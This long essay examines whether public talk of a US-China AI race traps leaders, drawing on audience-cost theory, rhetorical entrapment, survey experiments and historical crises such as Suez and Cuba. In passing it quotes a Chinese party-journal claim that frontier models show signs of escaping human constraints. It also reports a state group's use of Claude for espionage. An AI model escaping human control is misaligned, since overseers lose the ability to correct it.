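# How public talk of an AI race binds leaders, and which forums could let them back down

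## What it means for a leader to be bound by public statements

On 26 September 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" for artificial intelligence, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Six days earlier his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after talks with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng that Washington was proposing a "notification mechanism", a channel for warnings about AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026).

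Political scientists have long studied how a leader's public statements limit what that leader can do afterwards. Most of their work concerns threats of war. Suppose a president says he will fight if a rival crosses some line. If the rival then crosses it, backing down does the president more harm than if he had kept quiet. In 2025 and 2026, presidents, ministers and the heads of AI companies made a different sort of commitment by saying publicly that their side was in a race to build advanced AI and had to win it. If the older research carries over, a leader who came to think the race too dangerous might stay in it for fear of what people would say if he stopped.

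The September contrast may show a president who cannot say in public what his officials do in private, or Trump may mean what he says. A warning channel does not slow anyone down, so a government can want one and still refuse to slow down. Telling these readings apart requires some terminology.

The *race narrative* is the public claim that states or companies are competing to reach advanced AI first and that coming second would be a disaster. Trump gave a short version of it in Ireland on 13 September. Asked whether the industry should slow down, he said that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Whether or not the narrative is true, a leader who has publicly called second place a disaster has already told people what he would appear to be risking if he slowed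 down.

### Two ways that words bind

An *audience cost* is the support or standing a leader loses for going back on a public commitment. Similarly, a man who tells his family he is quitting smoking loses more standing if he fails than a man who tried without telling anyone. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used the term more narrowly, for the support or standing a leader loses at home by threatening another country and then backing down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, had modelled this loss as growing the longer the public confrontation lasts. Tomz used survey experiments to produce the first direct evidence that audience costs exist.

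Part of what looks like an audience cost does not bind the leader. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argued that the public can punish a leader for breaking his word and also for having made the threat in the first place, and they call the second punishment a belligerence cost. Once he has made the threat, he bears the belligerence cost whether or not he follows through, so only the penalty for breaking his word gives him a reason to carry on.

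The pressure to be consistent can also push a leader towards restraint. The survey experiment in *Backing Out or Backing In* compared reactions to a president who backs down from a threat and one who enters a conflict after promising to stay out. The president lost support in both cases, though more for backing down from the threat. By the same logic, a leader who had publicly promised to hold AI development back would presumably lose some support for speeding it up.

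These studies concern military force, so applying them to AI is a large extrapolation. The public can easily see a president call off an air strike, but it is much harder to see that a laboratory has trained its next model four months later than it could have, and the public cannot punish a retreat it does not notice. A signed agreement with a rival, however, would be about as visible as a called-off strike.

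Public statements can bind a leader even if they contain no promise. *Rhetorical entrapment* means being held to a position because one's own earlier arguments leave no acceptable way to argue against it. For example, a flatmate who has always said that whoever dirties a pan should wash it has no acceptable argument against washing the pans when he dirtied them all.

Political scientists developed the idea by studying the European Union's eastward enlargement after the Cold War, which Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) revisit in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*. Some member governments did not want to admit the new democracies of Central and Eastern Europe. They gave way, despite their doubts, after supporters of admission shamed them for failing to live up to the community's liberal principles and earlier commitments. These governments all professed the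 same values and minded looking inconsistent. Leuffen and colleagues ask whether such pressure still works where governments do not share those values. One contributor, Thomas Risse, answers that even autocrats have to justify their policies to somebody. Washington and Beijing do not belong to a group with shared values, so arguing that there is a race seems more likely to bind a leader before his own side than before the rival.

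Audience costs and entrapment can easily occur separately. Imagine a minister who has never promised to outpace China but has defended every new data centre and subsidy by pointing to China. She breaks no promise if she proposes a slower schedule, but she is entrapped, because members of parliament will immediately quote her own argument back to her. Now imagine a president who has vowed to win the race without saying why. He can give many reasons to slow down, but he may still face audience costs, because the public may condemn him for breaking his vow. The minister needs a new argument and the president needs his audience to forgive a change of course, so a forum that helps one of them may not help the other.

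### Face, cover and venues

*Face* is a leader's standing in the eyes of onlookers, which a visible retreat can damage. A diner who has loudly insisted on paying for the table will still pay after seeing a high bill, because backing out would embarrass him. Face overlaps with audience cost but involves a wider audience, which includes foreign rivals as well as voters. Voters who feel let down can withhold their votes, and a rival who sees a leader back down may push harder next time.

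*Political cover* is an outside request, ruling or agreement that lets a leader present a retreat as something other than weakness. A teenager uses the same kind of cover when he says "my parents won't let me" to get out of a party he never wanted to go to. A deal on AI would give cover to both Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, since each could say that the other had signed too. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told *Fortune* magazine on 12 September that both men should get the Nobel peace prize if they reached such a deal. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reasonably treats this idea as bait for Trump, since the prize would be a reason to accept the deal.

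A *venue* is any body, meeting or channel in which leaders could propose, agree or announce a step back. A venue does not necessarily give them cover for doing so. On 23 September, the heads of two leading American AI companies asked the United Nations Security Council for shared international rules, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). A president could justify a step back by pointing to a Council resolution that asked governments to slow down, but a chief executive's speech in the same room would give the president much less cover.

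*De-escalation* means any visible step back from racing: slowing, capping or pausing development, sharing warnings, or accepting inspection. Some of these steps demand far more of a country than others. Bessent's warning channel would demand little, because the two governments would talk about dangerous incidents without any laboratory having to delay training a model. A leader's willingness to accept a warning channel is therefore only weak evidence that he would, or could, accept a pause.

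### Bound by something other than words

A leader may keep racing for reasons unrelated to anything he has said. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres needs the revenue. A president may lack the legal power to slow private firms because the legislature will not pass the necessary statute. Or he may sincerely think that his country will be worse off if it slows down.

Being bound by words is not perfectly distinct from being bound by interests, since losing an election is against a politician's interests too. A leader's public statements about a race bind him if slowing down would be easier had he never made them, with his debts, the laws and his convictions unchanged.

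A little notation makes this exact. Let $B$ be what the leader privately thinks slowing down is worth, $P_0$ the price he would pay for slowing had he kept quiet, and $P_1$ the price now that he has spoken. His words stop him only if

$$P_0 < B < P_1.$$

If $B$ is below $P_0$, the leader would not have slowed down even without his speeches. If $B$ is above $P_1$, he slows down despite the public criticism. Political cover works by lowering $P_1$, but no matter how good it is, it does not change the decision of a leader whose $B$ is small.

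$B$ is hard to infer from a speech. Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026) reports that Trump's stated reason for keeping apart from China on AI was that "we're leading by a lot". The same day, he compared fears about AI to what he called hoaxes, including global warming. Taken at face value, these remarks suggest a low $B$, because he sees a lead worth keeping and no danger worth making sacrifices to avoid. But a president who privately wanted to leave the race and feared the reaction to leaving would say much the same thing.

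A leader's private actions are better evidence, though still ambiguous. In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Trump himself had directed the dialogue with China on superintelligence, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. If so, Bessent was not acting on his own in September. But presidents order talks for many reasons, including to find out what the other side will offer.

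A politician who repeats a threat story for years to win budgets may also come to believe it. By then his $B$ itself has fallen, and no outside request will get him out of the commitment, because he no longer wants to leave it.

### Who answers to whom

The same sentence costs different speakers different amounts, because they answer to different people.

Trump cannot run for president again, so the votes at stake are his party's, and it is not clear that those voters would punish a slowdown. Superville and Tang describe AI as a major election-year issue, but the complaints they list, from Americans of both parties, are about lost farmland, water supplies and electricity bills near new data centres. Politicians of both parties were distancing themselves from the projects while Trump continued to back them. If slowing down did carry an audience cost for him, it might come from a narrower group.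 *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes allies who join him in dismissing the safety warnings as overblown or self-serving. His cabinet officers, including Bessent, answer first to him.

Members of Congress answer to their own voters, donors and party leaders, and Garekar found them divided and inactive on AI regulation. Members of a legislature can attack a president as weak for slowing down, but they can also pass a law that lets him say he had no choice.

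Xi faces no contested election, but he answers to the leadership of the Communist Party, to the foreign governments he is courting and, more loosely, to public opinion at home. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and promoted it to developing countries, according to Roytburg. Standing beside Trump at the White House, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Other governments could quote that public statement back to him if Chinese developers grew reckless.

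Frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable models, answer to investors, customers, employees and the governments that regulate them. Their leaders have talked about slowing down more readily than Trump has. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said on 12 September that the industry should slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Altman also told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. If these companies keep racing after such statements, money or the conduct of rivals is a better explanation than fear of contradicting an old slogan. They can at least make agreements within the United States. By 2 October Trump had announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six large American technology companies while still refusing to work with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work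 with China on AI safety* (2026).

International bodies answer to their member states. A UN secretary-general has no voters and depends on governments for appointment, money and any enforcement. António Guterres used his final address to the General Assembly to urge guardrails on AI. Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. That makes it harder for the UN to give him political cover for slowing AI development, because a president who has warned his supporters against an institution may lose more by seeming to obey it than by slowing down on his own.

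Whether an AI race exists, whether leaders have trapped themselves by saying so, and whether they want to leave it are separate questions, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The questions to test are whether leaders' own words would stop them from slowing down if they wanted to, and whether a forum could help. In the notation used earlier, that means asking whether any leader's $B$ lies between $P_0$ and $P_1$, and whether any forum could lower $P_1$ below $B$.

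## Who says there is an AI race, and whether there is one

People who disagree about whether there is an AI race often mean different things by it. The mildest claim is that companies and their home countries compete to sell AI and the chips that run it. This kind of competition has no set end and can go on for decades. A stronger claim is that governments are competing for military advantage through AI, much as they have with missiles and submarines.

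The boldest claim is that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and that whichever country builds it first will dominate the other for good. Many writers call this a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks, because they expect superintelligence to follow soon after.

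A minister who has warned that losing the AI race means permanent subjection cannot propose a slower schedule without seeming to invite catastrophe. One who has only ever talked about market share would have less to take back, because a company that comes second can still sell its products.

### How the claim spread

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps*, a 2019 report by the Washington think tank CNAS, said this view had become commonplace in the world's capitals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing a race with China to 2017 as well, when China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

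Researchers began to worry about talk of an AI race almost at once. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about both the race narrative and an actual race. They thought the dangers included developers cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They also thought the race was partly real, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and governments had announced ambitious goals.

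In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, told the government that it was not prepared enough for China's progress. The commission recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. By then, Paul Triolo writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, a general worry about misuse of AI had become a worry about China in particular, including the fear that China would reach AGI first.

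The boldest claim became much more prominent in 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read essay that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Werner observed in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) that over two years the leading AI companies and their investors had moved from promising benefits for all humanity to warning about China. In November, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

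The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The plan opens with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to its next sentence, which Arbel and Tokson quote in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that winning meant the world running on American technology. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction.

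The race, as the US government officially described it, was therefore mostly commercial, with military benefits. That leaves a president more room to accept limits on AI than the title suggests. He could agree to cap the training of the most powerful models and still say the United States was winning, as long as other countries kept buying American chips and software. Trump's slogan, "whoever wins AI wins", is vague enough to allow this too.

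He would still face critics in both parties. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has said that losing the lead in AI to China would mean falling behind in everything else, from the economy to education. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked of beating China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on how such talk weakens the case for regulation.

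### Counting race talk

Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, tried to measure how common this language was. They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for any description of AI development as a contest, including "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They also sorted the descriptions by whether the writer or speaker wanted to explain the state of the world, push for a change or criticise the framing itself.

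The number of articles with such language grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. Most uses were explanatory. The Americans who most often used the frame to push for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Among foreign speakers, those who did so most often came from the French and Russian governments. China's government is not on that list, but a search of English-language outlets would probably miss much of what Chinese officials say at home.

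CSET called these findings provisional. They do not establish much about the present, because the data end three years before ChatGPT came out. The researchers also counted rivalry between companies together with rivalry between armies, so the 2015 peak could reflect any of the three claims.

Newer counts are cruder. When the government asked for comments on its action plan, OpenAI sent a submission that mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invokes it in every policy proposal. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, found two mentions of China in the finished plan and complained that it lacked geopolitical perspective. Two documents cannot establish a trend, but in this case OpenAI, which was seeking favourable policies, mentioned China far more than the government did.

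*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, examined 62 academic publications that used the phrase "AI cold war" and traced the phrase to an October 2018 *Wired* article. Writers who accepted the phrase mostly pointed out that the same AI can serve civilian and military purposes. Critics said the phrase exaggerates China's abilities and helps technology firms and defence contractors.

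### Rivalry over chips and models

The commercial claim is the easiest to support, because the United States and China are both competing hard, whichever is ahead. In May 2025, the University of Technology Sydney reported that the United States led in the most-cited AI research, while China accounted for over 70 percent of the world's AI patent filings (UTS 2025). Patents are a poor measure of quality, however, and a tally that He and Heeks cite counts 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and 15 from China.

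They also now have separate supply chains for AI chips. According to Chris McGuire in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, American firms design their chips at home and have them made largely in Taiwan, while China designs and makes its own. UTS called Huawei's Ascend 910C chip comparable to the best American ones. But McGuire measures the total computing power a country can produce, which depends on both the number and quality of its chips. ChinaTalk headlined his assessment with the claim that Huawei can't catch Nvidia, the leading American chip designer.

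Leads in models seem to be shorter. OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that, contrary to the race metaphor, a leader who speeds up also speeds up its competitors, because knowledge leaks. Some of this leakage is deliberate copying. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models and train their own on them.

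Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. The West has stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in machines that print the most advanced chips, because both depend on factories and on skills that engineers cannot easily write down. So their argument is stronger for AI models than for chips.

### Rivalry between militaries

There is also good evidence of military competition. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a range of systems on the grounds that "speed wins". He also said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. China's army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Chinese military experts quoted by He and Heeks describe such abilities as "a focal point in major power competition".

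China has also used American AI against its rivals. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Around four of the intrusions succeeded. Dodge and Hochberg cite the case in a section that they say Claude largely wrote. The case is strong evidence of hostile use, but it doesn't show that China is racing, because a state can spy with AI without trying to build anything first.

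It is much less clear whether second place would be a military disaster. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon, who modelled audience costs in 1994, argues that even AGI would not let a country safely destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly feared such a strike might still attack first.

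### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The boldest claim depends on a three-step argument that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". First, AI systems take over AI research, so progress accelerates and even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. Second, the leader uses its lead to build weapons and defences good enough to disarm its rivals easily. Third, it uses or threatens force to stop every other AI programme. Anyone who accepts all three steps has reason to fear falling even a few months behind.

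Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-author of the 2018 warning, returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He thought it plausible that a leader could one day make its advantage permanent, but objected that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that the story that China is racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

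Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that the country's leaders had not made it a national target. The government was instead pushing businesses to adopt AI to raise growth. They concluded that there was a race to AGI, but that it was among American companies.

Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and China's planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Transformer also reports that the state has made no concerted move to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a crash programme would probably require.

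This is decent evidence, but it has two weaknesses. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the research behind Transformer's article, so the two accounts are not independent. And a government that was racing in secret would be unlikely to announce it in a five-year plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion in total, compared with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI.

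Chinese official language about AI risk has also changed. Beijing has long dismissed talk of a new cold war as a smear, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global plan that called for AI to be safe and controllable. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

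The essay weakens part of the 2025 case. If China was not racing because its advisers thought AGI was far off, that reason may be disappearing. Leaders who take an intelligence explosion seriously might want a deal to prevent one, or they might want to achieve one first, and one essay in a party journal is not enough to tell which.

Dodge and Hochberg would distrust the essay's warnings altogether. They argue that China favours international limits on AI because it is behind in models and hardware and would benefit from speeding up while everyone else slows down. They say American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. On this view, Beijing's calls for cooperation, including its new international AI organisation, are part of the competition.

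The incentive they describe is real. But a country that is behind and frightened would also ask for limits, so we cannot judge from the request alone whether China is sincere. Their evidence that China would cheat comes mostly from its record on trade agreements and from German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. It justifies insisting on inspection, but it does not show that China is trying to build superintelligence first.

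The American government's behaviour does not fit the boldest claim well either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), say that the dominant view in American politics favours keeping a general technological lead, and that the country could do this without racing to superintelligence.

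In a paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson counts "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. The race between companies includes superintelligence, since several of them say they are trying to build it. There is much less evidence that the superpowers are racing to build it.

### Whether the story could make itself true

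A false claim that there is a race could still start one. Werner described how this might happen while China was still behind. American companies tell Washington that whoever loses will be at the winner's mercy for good, and Beijing hears this too. If Chinese leaders believe it, they have reason to do whatever it takes to catch up, or else to stop the Americans, perhaps by disrupting the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. Americans then see China speeding up and conclude that they were right about the race.

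Some evidence suggests that the first part of this is happening. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American action plan came out. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote about an argument inside China, not about any decision to race.

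The effects of race rhetoric are also hard to separate from the effects of policy. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls and China's responses each make the other side more aggressive. Losing access to the best chips would push China to build its own even if no American had mentioned a race. American speeches about a race probably matter most for whether Beijing sees the controls as an ordinary trade restriction or as an attempt to keep China down permanently.

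If the story does come true, the leaders who told it will face a different problem. Suppose a president exaggerates the race to win support for data centres, and five years later China really is racing. He now has a rival to fear as well as critics at home, so slowing down alone is worth less to him than before (his $B$, in the earlier notation, has fallen). Political cover could still protect him from the critics, but he would also need some assurance that China was slowing down too.

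## How the cost of backing down grows: audience costs

A president who has said for five years that his country must win a race may find it harder to slow down in the fifth year than in the first. In the earlier notation, $P_1$, the price of slowing down after he has spoken, may rise with time. Political scientists have a theory of how this happens in military crises. It starts from the odd idea that a negotiator can gain by making it painful for himself to give in.

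### Throwing out the steering wheel

The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). One of his illustrations is the game of chicken, in which two teenagers drive straight at each other and whoever swerves first loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this, she will presumably swerve to avoid a crash. The trick fails if she doesn't see it, and if both drivers try it at once, they both die.

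Leaders can rarely make it impossible for themselves to back down. But a public threat makes backing down more damaging for them, and a rival who knows this may take the threat more seriously.

Schelling also thought a leader could be drawn into a contest without threatening anybody. "With chicken it takes two not to play," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011). Someone who publicly declines a challenge loses some standing by doing so. A government could likewise be drawn into an AI race because a rival announced one.

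### How the trap closes

Fearon turned the intuition into a formal model in 1994. In the model, two states are in a dispute, over territory, for example. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down, or prolong the confrontation by escalating. Each hopes the other will back down first, while the audience cost of backing down keeps growing.

A stripped-down version is enough to show the trap. Suppose the audience cost grows by $a$ every month, so that quitting after $t$ months costs $at$. Fighting costs $c$ whenever it starts. Quitting is worse than fighting once

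$$at > c, \quad \text{that is, once} \quad t > \frac{c}{a}.$$

The moment $t = c/a$ is the *lock-in* point, after which backing down costs the leader more than carrying on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that war costs the leader $c = 6$ and the cost of quitting grows by $a = 2$ per month. At the start, quitting costs nothing, so war makes no sense for him. After three months, quitting costs 6, the same as fighting. After four it costs 8, so he fights, even though the value of the territory hasn't changed.

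He might stay in that long because his rival could quit first. Say the rival also has $c = 6$ but faces a more forgiving public, with $a = 1$, so she locks in only at month 6. In month 4 she can see that he will no longer back down, but she would still lose less by backing down (4) than by fighting (6). So she quits and he wins. This is why Fearon expected democracies, whose leaders answer to voters, to do well in crises. But if both leaders have $a = 2$, both lock in at month 3. If neither has quit by then, they go to war, though in the first week either would have backed down rather than fight.

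In Fearon's model, both leaders may hold out past the first week because neither knows how much the other minds fighting. A leader with $c = 2$ locks in after a month, and one with $c = 10$ only after five. Leaders who dread war have a reason to back down early, while the penalty is small, so a rival who is still holding out in month 4 is more likely to be one who would fight. Each side learns about the other by waiting, but the penalty for backing down grows in the meantime.

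Fearon also counted the loss of whatever the two sides were arguing about as a separate cost of backing down. This loss, $s$, is the same whenever the leader concedes. Backing down at time $t$ therefore costs $s + at$, and lock-in comes at $(c - s)/a$. If $s = 2$ in the example, the leader locks in at month 2 instead of month 3.

In the earlier notation, $P_0$ is $s$, $P_1$ is $s + at$, and $B$ is the cost $c$ that the leader avoids by stopping. His public statements keep him in the race when $s < c < s + at$. This depends heavily on the size of $a$, and if $a$ is close to zero, his statements never trap him.

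### Measuring the penalty in surveys

In a 2007 study, Tomz tried to measure audience costs by asking Americans to judge how a president handled an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another he threatened to intervene and then didn't. American troops stayed home in both versions, so any difference in approval should come from the empty threat. Tomz also varied the attacker's type of government, its motive, its strength and the American interests at stake, so that the result would not depend on the details of one scenario.

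The empty threat lowered the president's approval by 16 percentage points. Among people who disapproved, 72 percent gave his inconsistency as the reason. Approval fell further when the president had made a show of force than when he had only talked. This fits Fearon's claim that audience costs rise as a crisis goes on, although Tomz varied how far the president had gone and not how many months had passed.

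*Backing Out or Backing In* repeated the exercise in 2014 with 2,226 Americans recruited online, who were younger and more often male than the population. The approval figures show how much each kind of broken commitment cost the president:

| What the president said | What he then did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Will intervene | Stayed out | 29% |
| Will intervene | Intervened | 53% |
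| Will stay out | Intervened | 41% |

He lost 22 points for breaking the threat and 12 for breaking the promise. The penalty for breaking the threat disappeared if he cited new information. One explanation in the study for the larger penalty is that the threat specified what would trigger American action, whereas people could take "we will stay out" to mean "for now". If so, leaders would be penalized less for breaking vaguer commitments. This matters a good deal for AI, but the study did not test it.

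The smaller of the two penalties may not be real. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports that when the experiment was rerun in the summer of 2021, the president again lost support for dropping a threat but lost none for fighting after promising not to. If the same goes for AI, a leader could lose less support by breaking a promise of restraint than by breaking a promise to race.

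Even the larger penalty may be partly a belligerence cost, because a simple comparison does not separate displeasure at the threat from displeasure at the retreat. Kertzer and Brutger separated the two in an experiment and concluded that the usual design may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. They also found that the result depended considerably on the leader's constituency, so a president whose supporters dislike threats could be better off backing down from one.

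*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) further weakens the national-honour explanation. In that study, much of the penalty came from people concluding that a president who backs down is bad at his job. The researchers wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that earlier work had overestimated audience costs for this reason. This matters to a leader who wants to back down, because he can do little about having broken his word but may be able to persuade people that he knows what he is doing.

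The lock-in point also depends on what fighting would cost the leader, which Tomz did not measure. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) ran two large survey experiments that recorded approval after every possible outcome, including war. They found that presidents could change the size of the audience cost by rhetoric alone. So leaders partly control $a$, which the simple formula ignores.

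The experiments above are all about war. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) tested trade, which is probably closer to AI policy, and found a different pattern. A broken trade commitment changed the views only of people who had no opinion on the trade policy itself. Everyone else judged the leader by whether they liked what he did. If the same is true of AI, someone who already wants development to slow down would not mind that the president once promised the opposite. The broken promise would hurt him with people who have not made up their minds, and there may be many of them on a technical subject.

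The evidence is mixed on whether audience costs constrain Donald Trump, who often reverses himself. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, ran an experiment during the presidential transition of 2016 and found that Republicans and Democrats punished him equally for backing down from a threat. That is surprising given how loyal his voters are, but he had not yet taken office. *Trade Rage*, a study of audience costs in trade, reports that as president he threatened tariff increases, delayed one in December, and then in February put off the new deadline indefinitely. The study treats this as a puzzle for the theory, since a president who was punished heavily for each retreat should have stopped making the threats. Perhaps the punishment was mild, or perhaps voters had come to hear his threats as opening bids.

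### Looking for the penalty in real crises

Survey respondents learn exactly what the president said and, a moment later, that he did not do it. Voters in real life are busy, and a president's staff will work hard to give them a different account. Snyder and Borghard therefore looked for audience costs in crises after 1945. They picked cases with clear threats and an attentive public, where the theory should have been most likely to hold. They found no example of the ideal case, in which the public opposed a threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out.

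The Suez crisis of 1956 comes closest to a natural test, because a democracy issued a very clear ultimatum and failed to see it through. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the canal in July. At the end of October, Britain and France gave Egypt twelve hours to pull its forces back from the canal and let British and French troops in. When Nasser refused, the two countries bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force. They stopped on 6 November after the United States threatened Britain's access to dollars.

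Backing down hardly hurt the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, in the polls. In September, 49 percent of the British public had disapproved of the idea of an ultimatum and 34 percent had approved. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Eden had handled the crisis. Critics attacked him for using force and for lying to Parliament about a secret plan with Israel, but they mostly ignored that he had retreated after issuing an ultimatum. A small group of Conservatives wanted to fight on, but they had wanted to fight before the ultimatum too. Eden resigned in January because of his health, though the hawks may have gently pushed him, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

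Snyder and Borghard conclude that the public mostly cares about the policy. The British had not wanted a war, so they forgave a leader who stopped one. Jimmy Carter threatened Iran over the American hostages in 1980, did not follow through after a failed rescue, and lost the election, but the public would probably have been as angry with a president who had said nothing. People were angry about the hostages, and had turned hawkish before he threatened military action. By January, 58 percent thought he should have acted more strongly.

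The Cuban missile crisis supports the theory better. In September 1962 John F. Kennedy warned publicly that the "gravest issues" would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When the missiles turned out to be there already, he was recorded telling his advisers, half joking, that he should have said the month before that the United States didn't care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks.

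Even so, the warning left Kennedy more than one option. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that it had promised action without saying what kind, so a blockade would satisfy it just as an invasion would. Republican critics had also goaded Kennedy into giving the warning. Snyder and Borghard suspect that when audience costs do appear, a hawkish public has usually pushed the leader into the commitment and then watches whether he keeps it. It is then hard to tell how much of the leader's trouble comes from the commitment and how much from the hawks.

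Most leaders avoid getting that far. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied crises across the twentieth century and found no case in which a threat committed a leader who wasn't already committed. Leaders preferred phrases like "grave consequences", which leave the time, the place and the response open. In 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of audience costs in them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Audience cost*.

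Defenders of the theory reply that if leaders fear audience costs, they will avoid threats they may have to abandon, so historians will find few cases in which a leader bluffs and is punished for it. This is a fair point about how often such cases occur, but as Snyder and Borghard answer, some leaders do abandon public threats, and we can look at what happened to them in cases such as Suez.

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) tried to account for leaders' caution by building it into a model. They estimated audience costs for 125 countries by finding the values that best reproduced the actual record of disputes. In their model, a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes because its opponents give way faster, but higher audience costs in every country would mean more peace. These estimates depend on the assumption that leaders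 behave as the model describes. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, argued that nobody had made a compelling case for or against audience cost theory.

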